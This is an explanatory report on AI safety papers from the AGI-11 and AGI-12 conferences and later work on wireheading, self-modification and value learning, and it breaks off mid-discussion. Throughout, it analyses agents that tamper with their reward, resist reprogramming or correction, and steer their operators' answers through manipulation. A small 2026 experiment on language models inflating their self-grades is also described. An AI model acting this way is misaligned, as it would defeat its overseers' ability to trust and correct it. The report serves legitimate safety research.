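# Safety papers at the AGI-11 and AGI-12 conferences, 2011–2012

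## What were these conferences, and why did they hear safety papers?

The Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) conferences are yearly research meetings on machines that could do all the intellectual tasks that people can, or more. At AGI-11 and AGI-12, held in 2011 and 2012, a few authors asked how a very capable machine might defeat its designers' purposes, a question most speakers did not address. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau examined ideal agents that can alter their own inputs, code and memory. In *Learning what to value*, Dewey (2011) proposed an agent that is uncertain about its goals and learns them. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, looked for ways to avoid unintended behaviour.

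Readers remember these papers mainly for their method. Earlier writers had argued in prose that advanced machines would protect themselves and gather resources. These papers instead express the agent as a formula and derive what the formula implies when the agent gains a power that real machines may have, such as access to its own program.

### Two meetings about building general intelligence

According to Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the proceedings of AGI-11, the AGI conferences gathered people who thought the time had come to return to the first AI researchers' aim of building thinking machines. The task had proved hard, and for decades most later researchers had worked on "narrow AI", systems for specific, tightly limited tasks.

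Google hosted AGI-11 at its headquarters in Mountain View, California, from 3 to 6 August 2011. The programme committee accepted 28 of the 103 submissions as full papers and 26 as short ones. The keynote speakers included Ernst Dickmanns, a pioneer of self-driving cars, and Peter Norvig of Google, co-author of the most cited AI textbook. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of DeepMind, sat on the committee. The Foresight Institute's *Report on Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence published* quotes the organiser, Ben Goertzel, as saying that more than 200 people came. Participants told Goertzel that the series had become somewhat less maverick and begun to feel like "normal science".

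The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University, hosted AGI-12 at St Anne's College, Oxford, from 8 to 11 December 2012. The conference received 80 submissions and accepted 34 papers, according to its proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Bach, Goertzel and Iklé, 2012). FHI's director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave a keynote on the future evolution of advanced AGIs and the dynamics of their goal systems. The other keynotes were about humanoid robots, cognitive robotics and creativity.

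Safety took up little of either programme. Of the 54 papers accepted for AGI-11, about five concern safety, judging by their titles and abstracts: two by Orseau and Ring, one by Mark Waser, and short papers by Dewey and by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI). The organisers gave eight speakers or teams a total of eighty minutes one afternoon for talks on the ethics of advanced AGI, according to the AGI Conference's *Schedule* for 2011. Dewey and Yudkowsky presented posters. Of the AGI-12 papers listed in dblp's *AGI 2012*, four are clearly about safety, two by Hibbard and two by Orseau and Ring. The others include work on robot manipulation, analogy, language and models of the mind.

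The submission rules explain much of this. The call for papers for AGI-12, which survives as ILLC's *The Fifth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI@Oxford)* (2012), invited work on every aspect of the field, provided that each paper contributed to the development of AGI. A paper arguing for hesitation in building AGI would have had trouble meeting that condition. Orseau and Ring could meet it because their papers also extended the mathematical theory of ideal agents.

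They won the $1,000 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize in 2011 for their theoretical work. The citation, on the AGI Conference's *Prizes* page, praises their two papers as steps from abstract theory towards real AGI systems in the world and doesn't mention danger. In 2012 they won the Kurzweil Award for Best Idea, according to Muehlhauser (2013) in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. They shared it with a paper on attention mechanisms, according to IIIM, the Icelandic institute whose director co-wrote that paper.

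Money specifically for safety research came from outside the conferences. MIRI sponsored a $1,000 "Turing Prize" for research on safe architectures or goals for AGI, open to contributors to AGI-12 and its companion meeting (Oxford Martin School, *Artificial General Intelligence*, 2012). Hibbard won it for *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. Hobson (2012), in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, reports that Hibbard compared the work to the study of climate change, saying that organisations with large resources would build AI and that he belonged to a community that studied the possible dangers.

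### Arguments in prose: Omohundro and Waser

Safety had already come up at the first AGI conference, where the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave a talk on 3 March 2008 at the University of Memphis. The transcript is in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). In the paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argues that a system with a harmless goal may still do harm. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that a sufficiently advanced system will have unless its designers counteract it.

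According to the argument, a system that pursues a goal has reason to model its own operation and improve itself, since a better system is more likely to reach the goal. As it improves, it has reason to make its goals precise by expressing them as a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each possible history or outcome. It will then guard that function against change, because a later version of itself with a different function would no longer serve the present goal. It will also guard the instruments it uses to measure utility against corruption. Finally, it has reason to protect itself and gather resources, since both help with nearly any goal.

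Omohundro allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their own utility functions. It is hard to tell which systems those are, because his argument is about AI systems "of any design" and gives no definition of an agent from which to calculate the answer. Ring and Orseau later described ideal agents that corrupt the measurements Omohundro expected nearly every system to protect.

Waser's reply to Omohundro at AGI-11 was also in prose. In *Rational Universal Benevolence*, a full paper in the volume edited by Schmidhuber and colleagues, Waser objected that Omohundro had overlooked cooperation, which also helps with nearly any goal. But Waser mainly criticised Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI", a machine with one top goal, to be good for humans. It would work out what that goal means from what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Waser doubted that the wishes of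 such a varied species would converge. Yudkowsky had conceded a real possibility that 80 per cent of people would vote to disenfranchise the other 20. Early errors might also be fatal before the machine had the computing power to correct them.

Waser proposed instead to give moral standing to anything that has goals, learns and improves itself. Cooperation would limit each agent's conduct rather than be something to maximize, so agents could pursue other aims within that limit. They would band together to punish cheats.

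Waser's argument depends heavily on what happens when one party is far stronger than the rest. Waser cites two researchers, Fox and Shulman, for the view that kindness benefits an agent only while differences in power are fairly small, and answers that no agent can be sure a stronger one will not appear and punish its abuses. Whether that answer holds depends on how likely the agent thinks such a punisher is and how much it could gain in the meantime, but Waser estimates neither. The argument relies largely on human evolution, in which no individual was ever strong enough to do without the others.

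### AGI-Impacts

In 2012 FHI held a meeting devoted to the subject, AGI-Impacts, on 10 and 11 December at St Anne's College. PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)* (2012) lists four organisers, all at Oxford: Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom, Vincent Müller and Anders Sandberg. The fullest account is Müller's *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), the editorial of the journal volume that followed. Müller and Bostrom led the academic side, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran the practical side with help from Dewey and others.

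About 150 people attended the main AGI meeting, and the vast majority also came to AGI-Impacts, at no extra charge. Müller credits the AGI community with starting the connection. The small share of safety papers in the proceedings is therefore poor evidence that the builders of AGI did not care about safety.

The organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11 after double-blind review. Omohundro gave one keynote. It began, according to the abstract in Omohundro's *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2012), from machines that would soon make some of their own decisions, such as self-driving vehicles and military drones. The security expert Bruce Schneier gave the other, on trust. Nine of these thirteen contributions reached the special volume of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in 2014. Because the authors had written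 more about risks than about impacts in general, Müller dropped "impacts" from its title. The nine papers, as Müller summarises them, are these:

- Steve Omohundro argues that even a chess program could turn to breaking into computers and robbing banks for resources, and calls for mathematical proofs of safety.
- Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh test five famous predictions about AI and find them poor, the optimistic ones especially.
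- Ted Goertzel expects progress in AI over the next decade or more to depend increasingly on work towards general intelligence.
- Miles Brundage finds serious limits to any attempt to give machines an ethics, and traces them to the nature of ethics itself.
- Roman Yampolskiy asks how to stop an agent from satisfying its utility function by some simple and useless trick.
- Ben Goertzel describes a design that might keep its benevolent goals while it learns and grows more intelligent.
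- Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov outline an ideal agent that learns values from more "mature" systems instead of pursuing reward.
- András Kornai argues, from the ethics of the philosopher Alan Gewirth, that a sufficiently rational and autonomous agent must come to understand what is moral.
- Anders Sandberg considers whether a computer emulation of a brain, such as that of a laboratory animal, could suffer or have rights.

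Müller ended the editorial with doubts about the whole undertaking. Researchers were trying to control a machine before anyone knew what form it would take, when it might arrive or how quickly. The usual proposals were to make it friendly, to confine it, or to trust that it would be good. All of them depended on the assumption that a superintelligence would be an agent with goals, rather like a person. But it might have no goals at all, and critics of AI had long given reasons to think full agency was unlikely. Müller also wondered whether having goals, as opposed to a utility function in the technical sense, requires the ability to feel pain and pleasure. If so, people would owe such an agent moral treatment. Without the assumption of agency, though, researchers have little to reason from, because calling a system "intelligent" conveys so little about it. The field risked looking "more like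 theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy".

Müller continued anyway because the stakes were high and he believed cautious progress was better than none. A 3 per cent chance that a plane will crash is reason enough to get off it, and a similar chance of human extinction is reason enough for research. This comparison does not resolve Müller's worry about whether such research can be rigorous.

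Mathematical models of agents address half of that worry. Orseau and Ring assume only a utility function in the technical sense, so their conclusions apply to anything that chooses as their formula prescribes, whether or not it has feelings. The mathematics cannot establish whether a real machine would choose that way.

### The agent as a formula

Orseau and Ring set out the model in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, the first paper in the volume edited by Schmidhuber and colleagues. At each time step, the agent takes an action, *a*, and the environment returns an observation, *o*. The interaction history, *h*, is the record of all actions and observations so far.

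The agent does not know which environment it is in. Each possible environment is a computer program, *q*, that takes in actions and prints observations. The agent starts with a prior, which gives each program a weight ρ(*q*) for how likely the agent considers it before seeing anything. After each observation, the agent rules out the programs that would not have printed it and raises the weights of the rest in proportion. The probability of seeing *o* next, after history *h* and action *a*, is written ρ(*o* | *ha*) and equals the fraction of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that would print *o*.

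To prefer one future to another, the agent needs a utility function, *u*, which here gives every history a value between 0 and 1. For a reinforcement learner, each observation includes a number, the reward, and the utility of a history is its latest reward. A horizon function, *w*, sets how much each future step counts. In the simplest case, steps up to a fixed distance ahead count fully and later ones don't count.

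Two equations then define the value, *v*, of a history and of an action:

v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

In the first equation, the value of a history is its utility times the weight for that step, plus the value of the best next action. In the second, the value of an action is the average value of the histories it might lead to, with each possible observation counted according to its probability. Each equation refers to the other, so the calculation branches through every possible future up to the horizon. The agent takes the action with the highest value, receives an observation and calculates again.

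For example, suppose two programs remain, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent can pull one of two levers at each step. The left lever pays a reward of 1 if the more likely program is true and 0 otherwise; the right lever pays 0.5 in either case. With one step to go, left is worth 0.8 and right 0.5. With two steps to go, an agent that pulls left first learns which program is true and can switch to the right lever if it was wrong, so left is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7. Pulling right first reveals nothing, so it is worth 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. The agent explores because the information raises its expected reward, so it doesn't need curiosity as a separate motive.

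AIXI, created by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the special case in which the agent is a reinforcement learner and the prior favours simplicity. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. Hutter sat on the steering committee of the AGI conferences, and many people in the audience would have known the idea.

No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation covers infinitely many programs. Orseau and Ring accept this because, they argue, only an incomputable agent can be sure of finding the best strategy, which makes it a limit against which to measure real agents. The ideal agent is also useful for studying safety, because if even it goes wrong, more computing power will not fix the fault. A limited machine may not go wrong in the same way, however, since it may never find the strategy that the ideal agent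 would. Orseau and Ring label most of their results "statements" and "arguments", because full proofs would have needed much more formalism and space.

Orseau and Ring open their paper by challenging the usual model's assumption that the agent is outside its environment. In that model, only actions pass from the agent to the world, and only observations come back. The agent's program is not part of the world, so nothing in the world can damage it and no action can change it. The first equation relies on this assumption, because its term for the best next action is correct only if the same agent, with the same utility function, will still be there to choose. In a real computer, the program and memory are physical, so a person, an accident or the machine itself could rewrite the program or erase the memory. In four papers in 2011 and 2012, they added these possibilities to the model.

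## What does an agent do if it can alter its own inputs or code?

Orseau and Ring presented their first two papers back to back on the last morning of AGI-11, according to the AGI Conference's schedule. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, the agent can rewrite its own program, and the environment can read that program but not change it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau let the agent alter its own observations, and finally let the environment rewrite the agent.

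### The Simpleton Gambit

An environment that can read an agent's program can offer the agent very high utility on condition that it turns itself into a program that always takes the same action. Orseau and Ring called this offer the Simpleton Gambit and used it to ask whether agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. The LessWrong wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit* adds that an agent that wrongly believes it has such an offer gives up its power to choose and gets very little for it.

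Whether an agent accepts depends on what it values. Orseau and Ring compared four kinds of agent that all use the two equations already given to choose actions and differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | All steps up to a fixed distance ahead, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations show that the agent has reached its goal (at most once), otherwise 0 | All steps, each half as much as the one before |
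| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | All steps up to a fixed distance ahead, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(*h*), where ρ(*h*) is the total prior weight of the programs that fit the history | One distant step only |

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility rises as it rules out hypotheses about its environment. Suppose the hypotheses are four programs, each with a starting weight of 0.25. If all four would respond to an action in the same way, none is ruled out, and ρ(*h*), the total weight of the remaining programs, stays at 1. If two would print one observation and two another, the action rules out two programs and ρ(*h*) falls to 0.5. The agent therefore prefers the second action.

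In the equations, the power to choose has value only as a means to utility. A reinforcement learner that expects an average reward of 0.6 over the next 100 steps will agree to become a simpleton, a program that can no longer choose, in return for a guaranteed reward of 1 at each step, because it would then receive 100 in total instead of 60. A goal-seeker will do the same if the environment offers to bring about the goal sooner. Even a knowledge-seeker should accept if the environment offers to reveal more than the agent could discover for itself. The prediction-seeker is harder to judge, since a program that has lost the ability to choose may also have lost the ability to predict.

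Orseau and Ring derived a notion of death from this. They call an agent mortal if its program can change so that it no longer optimizes its utility function. The gambit gives an agent a reason to make that change itself.

### The delusion box

The Simpleton Gambit requires an environment that offers the agent a deal, but an agent that controls its own inputs can give itself high utility without one. Ring and Orseau model this with the delusion box, which represents any mechanism that lets the agent change observations before they reach it. In a real machine, the mechanism might be access to the hardware that issues the agent's reward.

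The box is a function, *d*, from real observations to perceived ones. If the world sends the observation *o*ᵉ, the agent receives *o* = *d*(*o*ᵉ). At every step, the agent chooses both a program for the box to run and an ordinary action in the world. At first, the box passes observations through unchanged, and the agent has to learn from experience that the box exists.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) says the box in a sense formalizes wireheading, which means getting high reward by controlling the reward signal instead of doing the task. The name comes from 1950s experiments in which rats neglected food to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains.

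A reinforcement learner's reward is part of its observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. But it may be wrong about the box. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and *r* the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau compare the two choices:

- Using the box is worth at least *p* × 1 per step, even if the agent gets nothing when there is no box.
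- Leaving the box alone is worth at most *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × 1, which allows for a perfect reward when there is no box.

The agent must use the box once *p* is greater than *pr* + 1 − *p*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(2 − *r*) > 1, or

*p* > 1/(2 − *r*)

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 without the box will therefore use it by the time *p* passes 0.67, or 0.91 if it expects 0.9. These are the latest points at which it can switch, because both estimates are biased towards leaving the box alone. If the agent expected the same reward *r* in a world without a box, it would switch as soon as *p* passed *r*, which is 0.5 or 0.9 in these examples. A higher expected reward without the box delays the switch but cannot prevent it unless that reward is the maximum possible.

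The argument assumes that the agent has explored enough to become this confident. Ring and Orseau point out later in the paper that some ideal agents stop exploring, so an ideal agent might never become this confident.

The goal-seeker can switch to the box on much weaker evidence. Its goal is a condition on its observations, so the box can satisfy that goal by displaying the right ones. Suppose using the box takes 2 steps and reaching the goal in the world takes 10. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so the agent uses the box once *p* exceeds 2 to the power of −8, or about 0.4 per cent.

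The prediction-seeker makes errors in predicting the real world, and each error eliminates at least half the remaining weight of its hypotheses. The number of errors it makes before settling on the right program therefore depends on how much weight that program had at the start. The possible worlds that contain a delusion box together have more weight than the single true one, so the agent makes fewer errors learning that it has a box than learning how its world works. Once it thinks it probably has a box, it programs the box to produce a sequence it can predict.

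The knowledge-seeker gains nothing by using the box to alter its inputs. It already knows what its own program will display, and every world that contains a box would display the same thing, so the agent cannot use the display to tell those worlds apart. While it uses the box, ρ(*h*) cannot fall below the combined weight of all those worlds. By observing the real world, it can lower ρ(*h*) towards the weight of the true program alone. Orseau told Muehlhauser in a 2013 interview that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge, because whatever it could plant in the world for itself to find would not be new to it.

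Ring and Orseau claim only that the knowledge-seeker will not use the box "consistently", and their argument is about an optimal version that knows its environment from the start. They expect the learning version to behave similarly.

Of the three agents that use the box, only the reinforcement learner can still observe the world, because it changes only the reward and can go on reading the rest of its observation. Goal-seekers and prediction-seekers must replace the observations themselves, which blinds them. The reinforcement learner is more worrying because it can still act on what it sees.

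### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far, using the box has posed no danger to the agent. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's program inside the environment, which can change it, although an infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs it. At each step, the agent proposes the next version of its program, and the environment returns the version that will actually run.

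For comparison, the paper defines a survival agent, whose utility is 1 if its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. Such an agent may become very timid. For example, a world might delete the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this world likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it never finds out whether the danger has passed.

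Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal reinforcement learner acts exactly like the survival agent under these conditions:

- The agent knows its environment and has a delusion box.
- Its program can only be the original or a simpleton that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0.
- Changing the reward hides nothing, because the rest of the observation still contains everything the world sends, including the true reward.

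The original program sets the box to show a reward of 1 for as long as it runs. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the program is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. Both agents also look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices.

If the simpleton left the box set to a reward of 1, the reinforcement learner would lose nothing by having its program replaced and would have no reason to resist. This agrees with the Simpleton Gambit, in which the agent willingly gives up its program because the reward continues. The agent protects its program only when its reward depends on that program. Ring and Orseau nevertheless think the result applies more generally, and that real reinforcement learners with access to a box could behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". This would apply to a machine whose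 operators would cut off its reward when they replaced its program.

The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have a harder choice, because they need information to stay safe and the box cuts it off. A goal-seeker might first find a safe state and then use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest it could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. If pursuing the goal in the world is dangerous, it may prefer the box.

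The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, since it must remain intelligent to keep learning, and the threat of death makes it more cautious. Ring and Orseau argue that survival alone is not enough for it, using a simpler related agent that receives a utility of 1 whenever an observation surprises it. An intact program makes surprise possible for this simpler agent but doesn't guarantee it. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited to implementing AGI.

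### Faults in the knowledge-seeker

Ring and Orseau's arguments are not full proofs and do not support such a broad recommendation. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) supplied some of the missing rigour by proving that, for a class of horizon functions, the learning agent eventually behaves optimally by its own standard.

The formula for Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent gives people no special weight. If taking something apart would rule out more hypotheses than leaving it alone, the formula favours taking it apart, even if it is a person. Ring and Orseau showed that the agent behaves "in accordance with its design", which makes it predictable but doesn't make it safe. It is also of little use to anyone who wants a machine to do a particular job. Hibbard objected that its utility and horizon functions were very specialized, and he looked for a way to keep agents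 with other purposes from deluding themselves.

Orseau also described a flaw in the 2011 agent in the interview. It works only in deterministic worlds, where the same actions always produce the same observations. Every hypothesis it considers predicts one definite sequence of observations, so random noise keeps eliminating hypotheses, and the agent treats it as new knowledge. The agent could watch a detuned television for ever. Orseau accepted that one might call this self-delusion, the failure the knowledge-seeker was supposed to avoid.

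In 2013, Orseau fixed the agent with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter by letting it consider every computable world that includes chance. The agent can now hypothesize that the screen shows random static. Once it is confident of that, it learns nothing from more static, which then has no value to it. Orseau also expected the agent to move between sources of information instead of fixing on one. The change stops the agent from seeking out noise but does not make it care more about people.

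### When is self-modification harmless?

Ring and Orseau's results seem to conflict with Omohundro's claim that a capable system will guard its utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that the answer depends on how the agent evaluates its future. They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that would set its utility to 1 whatever happens. They then compare three ways of evaluating that change:

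- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that time. It gives the command, since everything will then seem perfect.
- An *ignorant* agent judges by its present utility function but assumes that its program will go on choosing as before. It is indifferent to the command, and may damage itself by accident.
- A *realistic* agent judges by its present utility function and foresees how the changed program would act. It refuses, because a player satisfied with any result would win fewer games.

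Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent changes its program only in harmless ways. The modified agent still chooses the best actions according to the original utility function in every situation that actually arises. Designers don't need to punish self-modification, and the agent can still make useful changes, such as speeding up its own calculations.

The proof assumes that the agent's observations do not depend on changes to its program. This excludes the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment reads the program and rewards the agent for changing it. The theorem also does not rule out the delusion box, so an agent that fully preserves its goals can still wirehead. Everitt and colleagues point out that their chess player might still alter the chessboard program to report wins, because this changes the information that goes into the utility function and not the function itself.

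Because a realistic agent guards its goals, it will resist its designers' attempts to correct it if they gave it the wrong utility function. It may also remove any random exploration they built in, because exploring usually lowers the utility it expects.

The theorem also requires an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that fall slightly short. Suppose an agent's choices can cost it up to ε in expected utility, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. Apart from a constant factor, the worst loss that self-modification can have caused by step *t* is

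ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the formula starts at 0.01 and reaches 10, the maximum possible utility, by step 67. A distant loss counts for little today, so a change that will ruin the agent's performance in sixty steps can look like a tiny mistake now. Agents that choose perfectly given slightly wrong beliefs or goals do not get worse in this way.

This is the worst case. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will decline so far, and their model leaves out any operator who might correct the agent. But every real machine chooses imperfectly, so the guarantee for ideal agents is little reassurance about real ones.

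### Language models that grade themselves

A small experiment tests whether the incentive behind the delusion box affects current systems. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarizing news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In each round, the model answered and received a reward, and training made highly rewarded responses more likely.

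The experiment had three reward conditions. In the control condition, the model's reward was an outside score for its answer. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but its reward was still the outside score. In the "self-grade" condition, the model's grade was its reward, which amounts to a delusion box that certainly exists and is always available.

Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average self-grade minus the average outside score. In the self-grade condition, inflation on summarization reached about 0.92. Llama's rewards there rose to about 0.95, but its outside score was only about 0.05, compared with an outside score of about 0.20 in the control condition. Inflation on the film reviews was only about 0.20. They suggest that manipulation is more attractive when a task is ambiguous and honest success is less certain.

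Inflation on summarization was still about 0.55 in the honest condition, where inflating grades earned nothing. The difference between that and 0.92, about 0.37, is the better measure of what controlling the reward added. The outside score was also rough, because it counted the words that a summary shared with a reference text, and a good summary in different words scores poorly.

Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right, so wireheading did not always replace the task. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner can also do both, since changing its reward leaves it free to act in the world, but it has no reason to work at the task once the reward is perfect.

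The experiment supports the claim about incentives more than the claim about reasoning. Ring and Orseau's agent works out that a box probably exists and plans to use it. The models in the experiment may have planned nothing, because training reinforced high grades whenever they earned high rewards. Africa and Ting tested only two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which could manipulate their rewards simply by writing a high number. Larger models might not do this, or might do it more subtly. Separating grades from rewards removed much of the inflation, but Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, which could inflate its grades to influence whether people trust or deploy it.

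## Can an agent learn its goals instead of pursuing reward?

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner takes control of its reward because its formula for choosing actions is based only on reward. In *Learning what to value*, also presented at AGI-11, Dewey looked for a better formula. The paper starts from the intelligence explosion predicted by the statistician I. J. Good, in which machines repeatedly improve themselves until they far surpass people. People's future would then depend on the machines' goals, so designers would need to find a goal that still suited people once nobody could control the machines.

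### Three ways to score a future

Dewey's agents look ahead to complete histories, *h*, which contain everything the agent will do and observe up to the end of its life. Let P(*h* | *a*) be the probability of *h* if the agent now takes action *a*, given what has happened so far. The three agents differ only in how they score a history.

Reward maximizer: v(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) · R(h)

Fixed utility function: v(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) · U(h)

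Value learner: v(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) · Σᵤ P(U | h) · U(h)

In the reward maximizer's formula, R(*h*) is the sum of future rewards. People can make such an agent useful by arranging for rewards to arrive only when it does what they want. But it will clean a house, for example, only while cleaning is the best way to get reward. Once it can seize the source of the reward, or threaten the person who hands it out, it has no reason to clean. Dewey concludes that a reward maximizer works for people only while they can force it to, and that an intelligence explosion would end their ability to do so.

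An agent with a fixed utility function, U, scores every future by the function it has now, so, like the "realistic" chess player described by Everitt and colleagues, it has no reason to rewrite U. But a fixed function does not by itself keep an agent from using the delusion box. A reward maximizer is a fixed-utility agent whose function adds up rewards, and Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker, which also has a fixed function, uses the box. Since U covers the agent's actions as well as its observations, a designer could write a function that gives no credit for favorable observations that follow tampering with the sensors. But the designer would have to foresee every kind of tampering and write down everything else that people care about. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), which cites Dewey, also assumes a future AI with a utility function over states of affairs, and warns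 that such a function is hard to specify.

The value learner has a pool of candidate utility functions instead of a single finished one. It scores each history by all of them, weighting each candidate by its probability of being the right one given that history. Dewey leaves the designers to supply both the pool and the rule of evidence, P(U | *h*), that turns a history into probabilities. If the right function is not in the pool, the agent cannot learn it from any evidence. Writing the rule is at least as hard as choosing the pool, since the rule has to specify what an order, a smile or a silence reveals about people's values.

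### Steering the evidence

A value learner scores each history using the probabilities it will assign to utility functions at the end of that history, rather than its current ones. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, explains why this matters with an example called "Cake or Death". An agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It gives equal probability to a utility function that counts cakes and one that counts deaths, and it can ask which is right.

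If the agent judges every future by its present, evenly divided values, it prefers not to ask. Asking is equally likely to lead it to bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5, or cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. If it instead judges each future by the values it will have by then, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. Armstrong notes that Dewey's formula still has a limited version of this flaw, because it fails to distinguish between worlds that the agent cannot tell apart.

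An agent that judges by its future evidence has a new incentive to choose what that evidence will be. In a footnote, Dewey claims that the agent cannot purposely shift the probabilities if they obey the axioms of probability. The idea is that an agent cannot coherently expect evidence to change its beliefs in a particular direction. If it expects the evidence to raise a probability to 0.8 on average, it should already hold that probability at 0.8.

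An example invented for this report shows the gap in this argument. An agent can make one drink. Utility function A assigns 1 to tea and 0 to coffee, while utility function B assigns 0 to tea and 10 to coffee. The two functions are equally likely to be right, and the operator knows which one is. The agent can ask the operator honestly, or it can steer the operator into saying "coffee".

| What the agent does | How its rule treats the answer | Probability of B afterwards | Expected utility |
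|---|---|---|---|
| Asks honestly | Believes it | 1 or 0, equally likely | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 |
| Steers the operator | Takes it at face value | 1 | 10 |
| Steers the operator | Discounts it | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

An agent using the face-value rule steers the operator's answer, while one using the discounting rule asks honestly, because a steered answer would give it no information. Both rules obey the axioms, which require only that the probabilities balance for each action taken separately. Once an agent using the face-value rule has decided to steer, it is certain of B before the operator speaks, so it never expects to be persuaded. It treats its own decision as evidence about what is valuable. That is absurd as a view of what the operator wants, but it is coherent, so Dewey's footnote is wrong unless the rule of evidence meets some further condition.

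Armstrong proposes one, called "conservation of expected ethics". Under it, no action may change the probability the agent expects to give to any utility function. The agent can still learn, since an honest answer moves the probability of B to 1 or to 0, and these average 0.5. The face-value rule violates this condition because steering moves the expected probability from 0.5 to 1. A capable agent would have many ways to steer, and Armstrong mentions leading questions, questions timed for when people are tired, bribes, threats and taking over the channel that carries the answers.

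Armstrong uses another version of Cake or Death to show that even this condition is too weak. The agent can make three of the easy option or one of the hard one, and will learn which is which before it acts. If it thinks cake and death are equally likely to be right, it plans to make three of whichever is easy, for an expected value of 1.5. Suppose it also knows that a reliable source, if asked, would say that the hard option is right. After asking, it would make only one of the hard option, worth 1, so it avoids asking. The condition still holds, because asking leaves cake and death equally likely on average. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, such as "death is easy". If asking would show that death is wrong whenever it is easy, the agent must already believe this, so it gains nothing by not asking.

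Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets the full condition, and suspected that it might be too strict to be useful. The paper's fallback is an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When its operators switch it from function *u* to function *v*, its score becomes

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

Here E is the expected value. The correction subtracts the value the agent expects under the new function and adds what it would have expected under the old one, so the agent has no reason to block the switch or to bring it about. But the agent also doesn't protect its future values. It would sacrifice anything it will later care about for a tiny gain now, and it may let the mechanism for updating its values break down.

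### Using reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, specify the rule of evidence that Dewey left out. In their model, a person observes the state of the world and gives a reward equal to that state's true utility. The agent treats the reward it sees as evidence about the utility function, but it may have tampered with the sensor that displays the reward.

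Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further condition, this value learner makes exactly the same choices as a reward maximizer. When it sees a reward of 1, it keeps only the candidate utility functions that give the present state a utility of 1, so the expected utility is also 1, whatever the candidates are. The same holds for any other reward, so maximizing expected utility amounts to maximizing reward.

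Their example is a chess player that can either keep the game level, which is worth 0, or lose it. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to the true function, under which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to a mistaken one, under which it is worth 1. The agent's best plan is to lose on purpose and set the sensor to show a reward of 1. A reward of 1 for a loss is consistent only with the mistaken function, so the agent becomes certain of that function and counts the loss as a success.

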